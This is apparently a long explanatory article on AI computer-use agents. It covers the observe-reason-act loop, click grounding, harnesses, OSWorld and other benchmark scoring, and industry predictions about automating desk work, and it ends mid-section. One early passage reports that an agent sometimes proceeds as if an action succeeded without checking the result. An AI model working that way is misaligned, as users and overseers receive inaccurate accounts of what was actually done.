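# Will AI systems soon be able to do most desk tasks on a computer? The predictions, the benchmarks and the evidence against

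## How does an AI system operate a computer?

AI companies use the phrase "computer use" to mean that an AI model works on a computer roughly as a person would, opening programs, reading what they display, clicking, typing and saving. These models are large language models that accept pictures as well as text, but on their own they can only produce text. A model becomes a computer-use agent when someone connects it to a computer so that it can repeatedly observe the machine's state and act on it until it has finished a task. In 2025 and 2026, the heads of several AI companies predicted that AI would handle most of what people do at a desk within a year or two. Judging these predictions requires some knowledge of how these agents work and how researchers score them.

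A desk task is any work that a person could complete using only a computer. General computer-use ability is the ability to complete such tasks across ordinary software, including software that nobody has prepared for AI.

As an example of a very small desk task, a worker asks an agent to enter the total from a restaurant receipt in her company's expense form and save the entry as a draft. She has a photo of the receipt on her computer. It shows a subtotal of £39.00, tax of £7.80 and a total of £46.80.

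### The loop

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both publish instructions for developers who build agents. Their instructions describe nearly the same cycle, which runs as follows for the receipt.

1. **Instruction.** A program sends the worker's request to the model, with a list of the actions available. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, as it stood in December 2026, the list has 17 entries, among them taking a screenshot, clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and waiting.
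2. **Observation.** The model usually begins by requesting a screenshot. The program captures the screen and sends the picture back.
3. **Reasoning.** The model works out what the picture shows and what should come next. The receipt is open, the figure to copy is 46.80, and the expense form is in another window.
4. **Action.** The model outputs a command, for example a left click at a point 640 pixels across and 60 down. The program carries it out.
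5. **New observation.** Another screenshot shows whether the form came to the front. Further rounds fill in the amount and press Save.
6. **Stop.** The model replies with an ordinary message and requests no more actions, or the program reaches its limit on rounds and ends the attempt.

The model can also return several actions at once, such as clicking the amount field, typing the number and taking a screenshot. The program runs them in order and stops if one fails. This takes fewer rounds, but the model can't check the screen between actions.

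The model itself judges when to stop, and it can be wrong. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes carries on as if an action had succeeded without checking the result, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot and assess the outcome after each step.

Many programs also provide an accessibility tree, a structured list of their buttons, fields and labels, which an AI system can read instead of a screenshot. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test environment that supports both, but its reported experiments use only screenshots, because accessibility data is often incomplete or missing and every platform can supply a screenshot.

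### Finding the right pixel

To carry out an action such as pressing Save, an AI system must find the exact place on the screen that the action refers to, because a mouse click needs coordinates. This step is called grounding. Anthropic's tool gives coordinates in pixels, counted from the top left corner of the screenshot. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes an agent that uses a scale from 0 to 1000 in each direction, whatever the screen's resolution.

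Clicks can miss for mundane reasons, such as a scaling error. Models accept pictures only up to a certain size, so Anthropic's sample code shrinks a screenshot of a 1512 by 982 pixel display to about 88% of its width and height. A Save button at (1000, 500) on the real screen appears at (880, 440) in the smaller picture, so the program has to divide the model's coordinates by 0.88 before it clicks. If the developer forgets this step, the click lands 120 pixels too far left and 60 too high, however good the model is. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* calls click accuracy "the foundation of any computer use integration". Small targets and look-alike controls also cause misses, which is why the tool has a zoom action.

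Grounding used to be one of the main obstacles. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the best-known test of desktop agents, named it as a main weakness, along with poor knowledge of how to operate the software. Models have improved a great deal since. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its flagship model, that Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of grounding alone, compared with 76.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Shen and colleagues still list clicks on a neighbouring control among the four most frequent groups of errors in their tests of recent agents.

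### Three routes to the same result

So far the agent has used the graphical interface (the windows, buttons and menus that people operate). It has two other ways to enter the £46.80 into the expense system.

An AI system can use the command line or write code. A short script could create the entry and attach the photo, if the expense system keeps its records where a script can reach them. According to *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), the loop stays the same, but the agent gets text and a code that marks success or failure instead of a picture that the model has to interpret. The paper also notes that commands are far more consequential than clicks and harder to undo. For example, a faulty script can alter two hundred expense entries at once.

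The agent can instead use a direct software connection, which the maker of the expense system provides so that other programs can submit entries. This avoids a lot of repetitive clicking. But *HybridCUA* (2026) notes that such connections cover only the functions somebody defined in advance for each application. The company's form may also have no such connection.

Current agents mix these routes because each covers gaps in the others. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) says, roughly, that commands are efficient for files, settings and bulk operations, while the screen gives access to visual work and to services that have no programming interface. *CUA-Universe* (2026) tested a model trained to use both the screen and a command line on 244 OSWorld tasks. It solved a net 41 more tasks with both than with the screen alone, a gain of about 17 percentage points.

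Commercial AI products can operate a computer through connections to other services, through the screen, or by writing code. When Anthropic released desktop control for Claude on the Mac as a research preview in March 2026, Claude tried connections to services such as Slack and calendars first and took over the screen only as a fallback, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic lets Claude take control of your desktop*. In its November 2026 developer guide, OpenAI recommends that GPT-6 Astra operate interfaces by writing code. That code may still move the mouse, so writing code and using the screen are not entirely separate methods.

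Scores labelled "computer use" can therefore measure different things. OpenAI's announcement of Astra lists three results under that heading. ScreenSpot-Pro tests grounding, OSWorld 2.0 tests long workflows that centre on operating graphical software, and Agents' Last Exam tests professional work done by any method. The paper *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, reports that only 34% of the public tasks in Agents' Last Exam name graphical software as the main tool.

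Agents operate a computer in different ways, even on the same benchmark. In the *OSWorld 2.0* analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, software interfaces and files, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on those and about 37% on the screen. These figures come from one run per model, so they describe only a style of working. Developers may also give their agents other ways to operate the computer. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gave its agent a command line on OSWorld 2.0, where the main official entries typically rely on screen actions alone.

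Although the route hardly matters to the worker with the receipt as long as the entry is right, it matters a lot for claims about general computer-use ability, because plenty of office software can only be used through the screen.

### The harness

A program called the harness takes the screenshots and carries out the clicks. It is the software around a model that supplies the model's observations, tools, memory and limits. OpenAI's *Computer use*, an earlier version of the company's guide, describes the harness as "the hands on the keyboard and mouse".

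The harness also manages the model's memory. Each screenshot takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units in which models process input and companies bill for it. Screenshots add up quickly in a long task, so many harnesses shrink or discard the older ones. Shen and colleagues gave their agents the current screenshot plus the three most recent steps. Under that rule, a total that the agent read off a receipt forty steps ago is no longer in the model's input.

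Some harnesses also divide the work between two models, one to plan and one to find the place to click.

Such choices can affect both scores and speed. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of tasks when the harness allowed one action per step and 18.2% when it allowed several. The difference is about five tasks out of 108, so chance may account for part of it. OpenAI updated the harness of Codex, its agent product, alongside Astra's release to make computer use faster. A benchmark tests a model together with its harness, so the same model can score differently in different harnesses.

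### Acting on a screen that has changed

The screen can change while the model is reasoning, between the screenshot and the click. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives an average gap of 6.51 seconds on OSWorld. Suppose that during those seconds a banner about an expiring session appears and pushes the expense form down the page. The agent clicks where Save was and hits the category menu. Su and colleagues call this a stale action, meaning one that was valid when the model produced it but became invalid when the screen changed.

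The opposite fault is premature observation, in which the harness takes the next screenshot before the page has finished loading. Harnesses usually pause for a fixed time after each action to avoid this, but nobody has a principled way to set the length of the pause. Su and colleagues found pauses from 0 to 10 seconds across OSWorld's official agent scripts.

In a talk recorded in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Mengqi Yuan, one of the researchers behind OSWorld 2.0, compared the agent to a person who closes their eyes to think and opens them to act. Chen and Wang's *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) presents a simple version of the problem, in which an agent has to click a drifting balloon. In the paper's illustration, the agent picks the correct spot for the picture it received, but the click misses by 84 pixels because the balloon has moved.

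A faster model would help, but so would other changes. At the higher balloon speeds, Chen and Wang's agent missed every time until its controller began updating the click position just before sending the click. It then hit every time, with no change in response time. Su and colleagues add a small second model that monitors the screen continuously and can interrupt the main model's reasoning or cancel a pending click. OpenAI's sample code checks again, immediately before clicking, that the permitted button is still under the pointer.

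### How a benchmark scores an agent

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading them. For a computer-use agent, each task has four basic parts:

- an instruction in ordinary language
- a starting state, which the benchmark restores before every attempt so that no agent finds another's work already on the machine
- a limit on steps or time (OSWorld 2.0 allows up to 500 steps in its main results, and OS-Omni 300 for most tasks)
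- a checking script that inspects the computer afterwards

The script generally checks the final state of the machine and ignores how the agent got there. Shen and colleagues write the score as g(s_T), where s_T is the machine's final state and g is the check written for that task. An agent that fills in a form correctly but never presses Save would therefore fail. Most checks are plain code, but some require judgement, such as whether an edited image looks right. OSWorld 2.0 uses another AI model for these checks, which account for 11.53% of the total points.

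Suppose a benchmark contained the receipt task, with these ten checks:

1. A new entry exists.
2. The amount is 46.80.
3. The currency is pounds.
4. The date matches the receipt.
5. The restaurant's name is correct.
6. The category is "meals".
7. The photo is attached.
8. The entry is in this month's report.
9. Its status is "draft".
10. No other entry has changed.

Binary success is the share of tasks on which an agent passes every check. Partial score is the weighted share of a task's checks that the agent passes, averaged across tasks, whether or not it finishes them. Suppose the check on the amount (check 2) is worth 3 points and every other check is worth 1, for a total of 12. An agent that copies the subtotal by mistake fails only check 2, so its partial score is 9/12, or 75%, but its binary score is zero. An agent that forgets the photo gets a partial score of 11/12, about 92%, and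 also a binary score of zero. An agent that does nothing still passes check 10 and gets a partial score of about 8%.

Partial scores and binary success rates can rank agents in opposite order. Suppose two agents each attempt twenty tasks, with ten equally weighted checks per task. The first passes nine checks on every task, so it has a partial score of 90% and a binary success rate of 0%. The second completes ten tasks perfectly and fails every check on the other ten, so it scores 50% on both measures. Despite its higher partial score, the first agent leaves all twenty tasks for somebody to reopen, while the second finishes ten.

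A system's partial score can be much higher than the share of tasks it completes. In the *OSWorld 2.0* paper of June 2026, the best configuration, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but completed 20.6% of the tasks. OpenAI's 72.6% for Astra on the same benchmark is a partial score on a subset of tasks that run without internet access, so it can't be fairly compared with either of the paper's figures.

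The human baseline is the success rate of people who tried the same tasks, and it is usually well below 100%. Xie and colleagues reported 72.36% for the original OSWorld, a rate that agents have since passed, and Shen and colleagues reported 77.3% for OS-Omni. The people in the OS-Omni study had basic software skills and had never seen the tasks before. An accountant who files expenses in the same system every week would presumably do better.

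## Who has predicted what, and for when?

The best-known predictions are mostly spoken remarks from interviews and podcasts. Heard quickly, they all seem to claim that AI will soon do office work, but they differ in three respects, and each one affects what would prove them right or wrong:

- scope, or how much work the claim covers (any task, most tasks, most jobs)
- bar, or what the AI has to achieve (do a task once, do it reliably, replace the person who did it)
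- deadline, or when it is supposed to happen

In a month-end reconciliation, an accountant compares a company's own record of payments with its bank statement and explains every difference. If an AI agent attempted the same reconciliation ten times and got it entirely right seven times, a prediction that AI would be able to do the task would be correct, but a prediction that it would do it reliably would be wrong, at least by the standards of accounting. If the agent has a 70% chance of success each month, and one month's result doesn't affect the next, its chance of getting through a year without an error is 0.7^12, or about 1.4%. A prediction that AI would fully automate the task would also be wrong, because somebody has to check all ten results to find the three bad ones. Job losses are a separate question, since the employer might cut an accountant because checking is quicker than reconciling,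 or might cut nobody.

The scope of a prediction matters just as much. A claim about "any task" is false if there is one ordinary task that agents can't do. A claim about "most tasks" can still be true if there are thousands, but that depends on how tasks are counted. If a lawyer sends forty emails for every contract she drafts, an AI that handled only the emails would do most of her tasks by number but perhaps very little of her work by hours.

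### Anything a person can do on a computer

Miles Brundage advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) until he left in October 2024. Around that time he predicted that within a few years the industry would have systems that could do basically anything a person can do remotely on a computer. This is a broad prediction, since remote work includes video meetings and phone calls as well as spreadsheets. Unlike the executives below, Brundage had no AI product to sell when he made it.

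Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI and later another AI company, went further in 2025, predicting that by 2026 AI would be able to do any job on the other side of a screen. Beyond individual tasks, a job includes deciding what needs doing, remembering what a client asked for months earlier and taking responsibility for mistakes.

In an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Stripe co-founder John Collison, Elon Musk said he would "be surprised" if "digital human emulation has not been solved" by the end of 2026. By this he meant an AI that could do "anything that a human with access to a computer could do". Musk's company xAI, which makes the Grok models, has a project to build this called Macrohard.

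Musk did not make clear how difficult the tasks must be for the problem to count as "solved". Later in the interview he said the AI would start with customer service, a business that he put at close to a trillion dollars and thinks takes only average intelligence. It would use the same applications that outsourced call centres already use, so nobody would have to build software connections for it. It would then progress to designing chips and mechanical parts with the commercial programs that engineers use. The end of 2026 is a far easier target if "solved" means that an AI can handle a customer-service desktop than if the AI must also be able to design the chip. The word "anything" in his own definition suggests the harder reading.

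Musk justified his confidence by analogy with Tesla, his car company. He called the planned product "a self-driving computer" and said xAI would roughly follow the path Tesla took with self-driving cars, but he declined to give details. His financial stake is large. He told his interviewers that digital human emulation would give a company access to "trillions of dollars of revenue". According to Patel, xAI's revenue at the time was reportedly about $1 billion.

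### Most tasks within 12 to 18 months

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, made two predictions in a *Financial Times* interview published on 11 February 2026. He expected AI to reach "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks", but gave no date. His second prediction covered white-collar work done "sitting down at a computer" by people such as lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff. He said that "most of those tasks will be fully automated" within 12 to 18 months, as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*.

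Suleyman's prediction is therefore narrower in scope than Musk's but sets a higher standard. The agent that gets seven reconciliations out of ten right supports Musk's claim, at least for that task, if "could do" means succeeding sometimes. It counts against Suleyman's claim because the task isn't fully automated, but it doesn't refute the claim, because he predicted full automation for most tasks, not all.

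Some press reports changed Suleyman's wording. Angelo (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, quotes him correctly, but the headline used "all white-collar work" when he had said most tasks. TechRadar introduced the same quotation as his belief that AI could replace white-collar job roles.

In June Suleyman objected to that kind of reading. On a podcast from The Verge, a technology news site, he insisted that he had said tasks, not jobs. His examples of tasks, according to IT Magazine's *Microsofts KI-Chef*, were sending an email, talking to a colleague and making a presentation. He was right about his wording, but he also said that people would get their work done faster. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that he expected AI to help white-collar workers complete tasks, which is a much lower bar than fully automating them.

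The scope and the deadline also became looser. *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) summarises the claim as AI automating mundane tasks, which may or may not be most tasks. According to IT Magazine, Suleyman also acknowledged that people could argue over whether the wider automation of work would take a few years, a decade or 20 years. He presented all this as an explanation of what he had meant, but Okemwa's article treats it as a reversal.

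In October Suleyman summarised on X an essay with a forecast that sounds very different. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote it for the first issue of a magazine that Microsoft AI publishes. He explained again his earlier estimate that AI could take over fairly simple office and cognitive tasks that make up about 20% of the work in the US economy. He expected companies to automate only about a quarter of that within ten years, or 5% of all work.

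Mynavi News' *Microsoft AI部門のCEO、AIによる雇用への影響は全体の約5%と投稿* (2026) suggests that the two forecasts needn't conflict, because Suleyman was describing what AI could do and Acemoglu separates that from what companies adopt. This only partly reconciles them. The forecasts do measure different things, since Acemoglu counts all work, including nursing and bricklaying, and Suleyman was talking about work at a computer. But Suleyman said in February that most of those computer tasks "will be" fully automated, which implies that companies will have adopted AI to do them. Although Suleyman shared Acemoglu's estimate, he may not agree with it.

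Microsoft sells Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, and has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic, so it gains if customers believe Suleyman's February claim. His boss, Satya Nadella, has the same interest but made a milder forecast. According to The Decoder, he expects AI to automate some existing mental work while new, more demanding tasks appear.

### Amodei on computer use

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has spoken about computer use more specifically than the others. In an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked him when an AI would match a video editor who had spent six months learning what Patel and his audience like. Amodei answered that a sufficiently advanced AI would do the job through "general control of a computer screen". It would look at Patel's earlier interviews, read what people were saying about them online,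 study his past edits, and ask him and his staff questions.

Amodei then named computer use as one of the things "actually blocking deployment". He recalled scores on OSWorld rising from perhaps 15% to 65–70% in 15 months. He still thought computer use "has to pass a point of reliability", but he didn't say how reliable it must be. His remark is more credible than a boast would be, because he was naming a weakness in a product his own company, Anthropic, sells.

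Patel doubted that better computer use would be enough for models to do whole jobs, as opposed to individual tasks. He said that models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking the best clips from a transcript, which requires no clicking, and that he can't coach them to improve as he would a new employee. Amodei thought AI companies could get most of the way without models learning on the job like this, and that they had a good chance of solving that problem within a year or two anyway.

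When pressed for a date on the video editor, Amodei guessed one to two years, "maybe one to three", and called this a 50/50 hunch. He was at least 90% confident about ten years. Patel also read out Anthropic's official expectation that late 2026 or early 2027 would bring systems able to "navigate interfaces available to humans doing digital work today", with intellectual abilities at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners and the ability to interface with the physical world. Amodei said that the description came from an essay of his, that the date was also a hunch and that he wouldn't be surprised to be wrong by a year or two.

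His better-known warning, from May 2025, is that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. People have exaggerated this one too, and Mousicos reports it as a prediction that AI could wipe out all white-collar jobs. Amodei was still issuing warnings in November 2026. Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, summarises the latest as a warning that AI could replace some entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

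People who use AI at work seem to distinguish between AI being able to do their work and losing their jobs. In an Anthropic report of June 2026, according to Mynavi News, more than a third of the Claude users surveyed expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their own work within 12 months, but only 10% thought they were likely to lose their jobs in that time. A common criticism of such predictions, made in The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026), is that the people making them don't sufficiently appreciate what other people's jobs involve. Claude users are hardly typical office workers, but this criticism applies less to them because they were judging their own jobs.

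### September 2026: has it already happened?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that computer use was "a particularly important part of what's new" and that the model could get through spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, also reports Brockman's view that "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model.

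These claims are about the present, so they have no deadline. The remark about speed is specific enough to test, but the one about AGI isn't, because Brockman described AGI as arriving in bits and pieces and said only that the feeling was reasonable. Filling in forms quickly falls far short of OpenAI's earlier definition of AGI, cited by Forlini, as a system that performs all economically valuable work at least as well as people do.

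Brockman also didn't claim that Astra can do anything a person can do at a computer. eChai's *Built with Astra AI*, which presents OpenAI's post about the launch, lists online forms, customer records, calendars, research and website building. OpenAI says that Astra leads other models in computer use, but a model that does so could still fail at plenty of office work. OpenAI was launching a paid product that day, and its demonstration for reporters was, in Forlini's words, "seamless, albeit staged". She adds that AI computer use was still not a mainstream part of working on a computer for most people.

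### The predictions compared

The table lists the predictions roughly by deadline, with Brundage's last because it has no fixed date.

| Speaker and date | Scope | Bar | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, September 2026 | Spreadsheets, forms and web pages | Does them, often faster than a person | Already met, he says |
| Mostaque, 2025 | Any job on the other side of a screen | Able to do it | End of 2026 |
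| Musk, early 2026 | Anything a human with a computer could do | "Solved", with no stated success rate | End of 2026 |
| Anthropic, as Patel quoted it in early 2026 | Interfaces used in digital work, plus Nobel-level intellect and links to the physical world | Has the ability | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | Most tasks in white-collar work at a computer | Full automation | February to August 2027 |
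| Amodei, early 2026 | The job of a video editor, and similar jobs | As good as a person with six months' experience | Early 2027 to early 2029, as a 50/50 hunch |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs | The jobs disappear | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| Brundage, late 2024 | Anything a person can do remotely on a computer | Able to do it | "A few years" |

Nearly everyone in the table had something to sell, so their exact words are worth checking, though that doesn't make them wrong. The heads of these companies can see unreleased models and internal test results, so they may know things that outsiders don't. Commercial interest also doesn't always favour the boldest claim. A company that sells AI to offices benefits if customers believe its products will soon work, but it may also benefit if those customers' employees believe they will keep their jobs. Suleyman's softer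 version in June could therefore have served Microsoft as well as his February one did.

### Which deadlines have passed?

As of December 2026, none of the table's dated predictions about general computer-use ability has reached its final deadline. The dates for three related expectations have passed, and the people involved have commented on the outcomes.

In 2023 Amodei told Patel that within three years it would be hard to tell an AI from a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel judged in early 2026 that this had come true. He was still dissatisfied, because he had privately expected any system that good to automate large parts of white-collar work, and that hadn't happened.

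Amodei also predicted in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of the lines of code within three to six months. In the interview, after that deadline had passed, he said that the prediction had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic. This is his own assessment, and it leaves unclear whether he meant the prediction to cover the whole software industry.

He complained that people had taken the prediction to mean that companies would need 90% fewer software engineers, and he described the steps in between. AI might write 90% of the code, then all of it. It might then do 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing features and writing memos, and later all of today's tasks. Even then, he argued, engineers could move on to higher-level work, although he expects demand for them to fall by 90% eventually. Similarly, an agent that enters 90% of the figures in the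 accountant's reconciliation hasn't done 90% of her job.

The third expectation was wrong. In May 2026 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. Mousicos quotes him as saying his "intuitions were just off". This is evidence against the quick replacement of office workers, but it is little evidence about what AI can do.

Mostaque's and Musk's predictions both have a deadline of the end of December 2026, and in their plain meaning they are unlikely to come true. Even by OpenAI's own measurement, Astra's partial score on OSWorld 2.0 was more than a quarter below full marks. This average doesn't prove that Astra would fail any single task every time, so Musk could still defend a weak version of his claim, in which "solved" means that an AI sometimes succeeds at most kinds of computer work. He could not defend "anything" if it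 means work that an employer could hand over without checking. Mostaque's prediction is harder to defend because he spoke of jobs.

Suleyman's deadline of 12 to 18 months falls between 11 February and 11 August 2027. A fair test would need a representative list of tasks from the occupations he named, a decision on whether to count tasks or hours, and a record of how many of the tasks AI completes without a person doing or checking the work. If the share is below half in August 2027, the prediction he made in February 2026 was wrong. His June version is very unlikely to fail, because it requires only that AI speeds up some routine work.

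The predictions with later deadlines are harder to judge. Amodei gave his guess about the video editor only even odds, so a miss in 2029 wouldn't show that he had been unreasonable. Employment statistics could show by May 2030 whether half of entry-level white-collar jobs have disappeared, but they wouldn't be enough to show whether AI was the cause. Brundage's "few years" would end in late 2027 if he meant three, but he could reasonably say he meant five.

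## What does it show that agents now outscore people on OSWorld?

Amodei quoted rising scores on the OSWorld benchmark in his interview with Patel. The people tested on it completed 72.36% of the tasks. An agent first beat that figure in December 2025, and by August 2026 the highest officially verified score was 90.2%. This is good evidence that agents can carry out short, everyday operations in ordinary desktop programs. It is much weaker evidence about desk work in general, because most of the tasks take a person only a few minutes and the people tested had never used the programs before.

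### What the tasks are like

*OSWorld* has 369 tasks on a real desktop running Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. Nine computer science students spent more than three months and about 1,800 hours preparing them. They collected questions and instructions from forums, how-to sites, video tips and online courses, using views and votes to judge which were popular. Too few of these involved several programs at once, so the team made up many of that kind itself. It took 84 of the 369 tasks from earlier benchmarks.

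The programs include the Chrome browser, the Thunderbird email program, the GIMP image editor and LibreOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office. Of the 369 tasks, 268 use a single program and 101 use several.

In one task, the agent must fill every blank cell in B1:E30 of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above. Before the attempt, a program starts a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) and opens the spreadsheet in LibreOffice Calc, so the agent begins partway through somebody's work, as an assistant often would.

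The agent then sends mouse and keyboard commands, which it writes in Python. It could click on each blank cell and type the value from the cell above. It could also write a short script that fills all the gaps at once, which few office workers would do. The benchmark accepts either method.

When the agent signals that it has finished, one function retrieves the spreadsheet and another compares it with the expected result. In some tasks, a program first saves the open file so that the check can read it. The check gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, although the scoring rule also allows a fraction for partial success. OSWorld has 134 different checking functions.

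Thirty of the tasks are impossible, usually because they ask for a feature the program doesn't have. The agent passes these by declaring them impossible. An agent that declared every task impossible would therefore score about 8%. That is higher than the scores of 21 of the 26 combinations of model and input that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024.

### Who set the human baseline?

The people were university computer science students who had basic software skills but hadn't seen the tasks or used the programs before. Their median time was 112 seconds per task, although a significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. They completed 267 of the 369 tasks, a success rate of 72.36%.

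*OSWorld* doesn't explain why people failed the other 102 tasks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, assumes the causes were a mix of ambiguous instructions, low motivation and faulty tasks.

The students passed 73.47% of the tasks in the image editor GIMP and the programming tool VS Code, and 70.51% of those in the browser, the email program and the media player. If unfamiliar software had been the main problem, they should have done worse in GIMP than in the browser. The similar scores suggest that many of the failures came from the tasks or the checks. This is weak evidence, though, because computer science students may find a programming tool easier than other people would.

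### The 2025 repair

By July 2025 the benchmark's users had reported about 300 problems. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes how a team of about ten people spent roughly two months fixing them.

Some tasks had broken because websites had changed. Shopping sites had begun to block automated visitors, and an internet speed-test site had removed the export button that one task required. Other tasks had been unfair from the start. One required double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, but its check didn't accept both reasonable ways of treating the empty line between them. Another required the agent to join two data files but didn't specify what to do with the second file's header row.

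The team mostly changed the checks rather than the instructions, so that old and new scores would stay roughly comparable. It also moved the benchmark to cloud computers, where up to 50 copies can run at once, and offered to run other people's agents itself. The repaired version is OSWorld-Verified, though many people still call it OSWorld.

XLANG Lab kept the human figure from the original study, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to people. A student who handled the empty line in the "wrong" way could have failed in 2024, while an agent that does the same thing now passes.

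### From 12% to 90%

The table shows the main steps in the score's rise. All figures except those in the first row and for GPT-5.4 come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results dated 7 August 2026. A "verified" result normally means the OSWorld team ran the agent, but trusted institutions can submit their records instead.

| Date | System | Conditions | Score |
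|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | GPT-4 | Original tasks, text description of the screen, up to 15 steps | 12.24% |
| August 2025 | CoACT-1 | Can write code, up to 150 steps | 60.8% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 | Can write code, ten attempts per task | 72.6% |
| February 2026 | HIPPO Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | Can write code, one attempt | 74.5% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Not among the verified results | 75% |
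| April 2026 | Holo3 | No separate coding tool, average of two runs | 80.4% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | Can write code, one attempt | 90.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | No separate coding tool, one attempt | 83.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | No separate coding tool, one attempt | 86.0% |

The GPT-5.4 figure appears in Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a collection of scores from several sources. Steel.dev, which tracks companies' claims about their own models, lists 86.1% from Alibaba for Qwen3.8-Max and an average of 85.4% over five runs from Anthropic for Claude Mythos Preview. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) likewise puts the leading agents above 85% by July 2026.

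When agents overtook people depends on whether they are allowed several attempts at each task or a separate coding tool. The first verified system to outscore people, in December 2025, made ten attempts at each task and selected one. A version of the same system that made a single attempt scored 66.0%. By February 2026, an agent that could write code outscored people with a single attempt, and by April so did one without a separate coding tool.

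Part of the rise comes from giving agents more steps per task. They had 15 in 2024 and 100 in 2026. In Yutori's copy of the results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100. But the extra steps can't account for most of the improvement, because an agent from the company GBOX.AI reached 64.2% in November 2025 with only 15.

Scores also depend on the harness. Anthropic originally reported 79.6% for Mythos Preview, then replaced this with 85.4% after testing it on a revised harness. The difference of nearly six points is more than twice the gap between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, whose results each come from a single run. OSWorld is therefore close to saturation. Its scores still distinguish strong agents from weak ones, but they are no longer a very reliable way to rank the strongest.

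### What Epoch found in the tasks

Epoch AI audited the repaired version of OSWorld when the best score was almost 70%. One researcher inspected every task and another reviewed a random sample. They judged the tasks realistic, since people do such things on computers all the time, but found that most were simple pieces of a larger activity.

OSWorld's tasks are short. The median task needs six clicks, key presses or text entries, according to an analysis that Epoch cites. A typical task is to turn the background of an open image green without changing the object in front. About 12% of the tasks need more than 20 actions, and 5% need more than 50. One of the longest, marking a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, takes 104.

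A large part of the benchmark also requires little use of the graphical interface. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, a window for typing commands. Installing a VS Code extension from a file, for example, takes one command. In another 30%, a script can replace much of the clicking, as it can in the task with the blank cells. Scores could therefore rise because agents have become better at programming rather than at using the screen.

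The official results partly deal with this by marking which systems have a separate tool for running code. But a model without one can still open a terminal on the screen and type commands into it. Epoch found that Claude Sonnet 4, whose harness had no coding tool, downloaded two Python packages to help it gather contact details into a table.

About 10% of the tasks depend on live information from the internet. In one, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for the following weekend. The check depends on items being at exact positions in the code of TripAdvisor's pages, so no agent could pass if TripAdvisor redesigned the site.

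Roughly another 10% contained serious errors, a rate Epoch says is about normal for AI benchmarks. In one, the answer key gave 24.93 where the researchers calculated 25.27. In another, the user asks for a rental car from the 10th to the 11th of the next month, but the check also requires the time on both days to be noon.

Many other instructions were ambiguous rather than wrong. One asks the agent to align a text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or only the words inside it. The two researchers disagreed about whether this was a fair question. In such cases the agent must guess what the task's author meant, and Epoch was surprised by how often guessing seemed to be the hardest part.

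Epoch audited OSWorld after the July 2025 repair, so the errors it counted are the ones that remained. The repair had addressed the same kinds of fault. The team replaced some of the websites, marked the tasks most likely to change, made many instructions more precise and accepted more correct answers. It may also have improved the instruction about blank cells, since XLANG Lab gives "fill all blank cells" as an example of unclear wording and the version Epoch saw names the exact range.

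The maintainers have kept fixing tasks since then, and by the time of the audit they had changed about another 10% of the instructions. Each fix makes the benchmark fairer but makes scores from different months harder to compare, since an agent may gain points when somebody repairs a task it could always do. These fixes would not change the length of the tasks or the share that a script can do.

### Correct work scored as failure

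Faulty checks can make agents look worse than they are. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Fifty-seven came from OSWorld-Verified and the rest from four benchmarks that use websites and business software.

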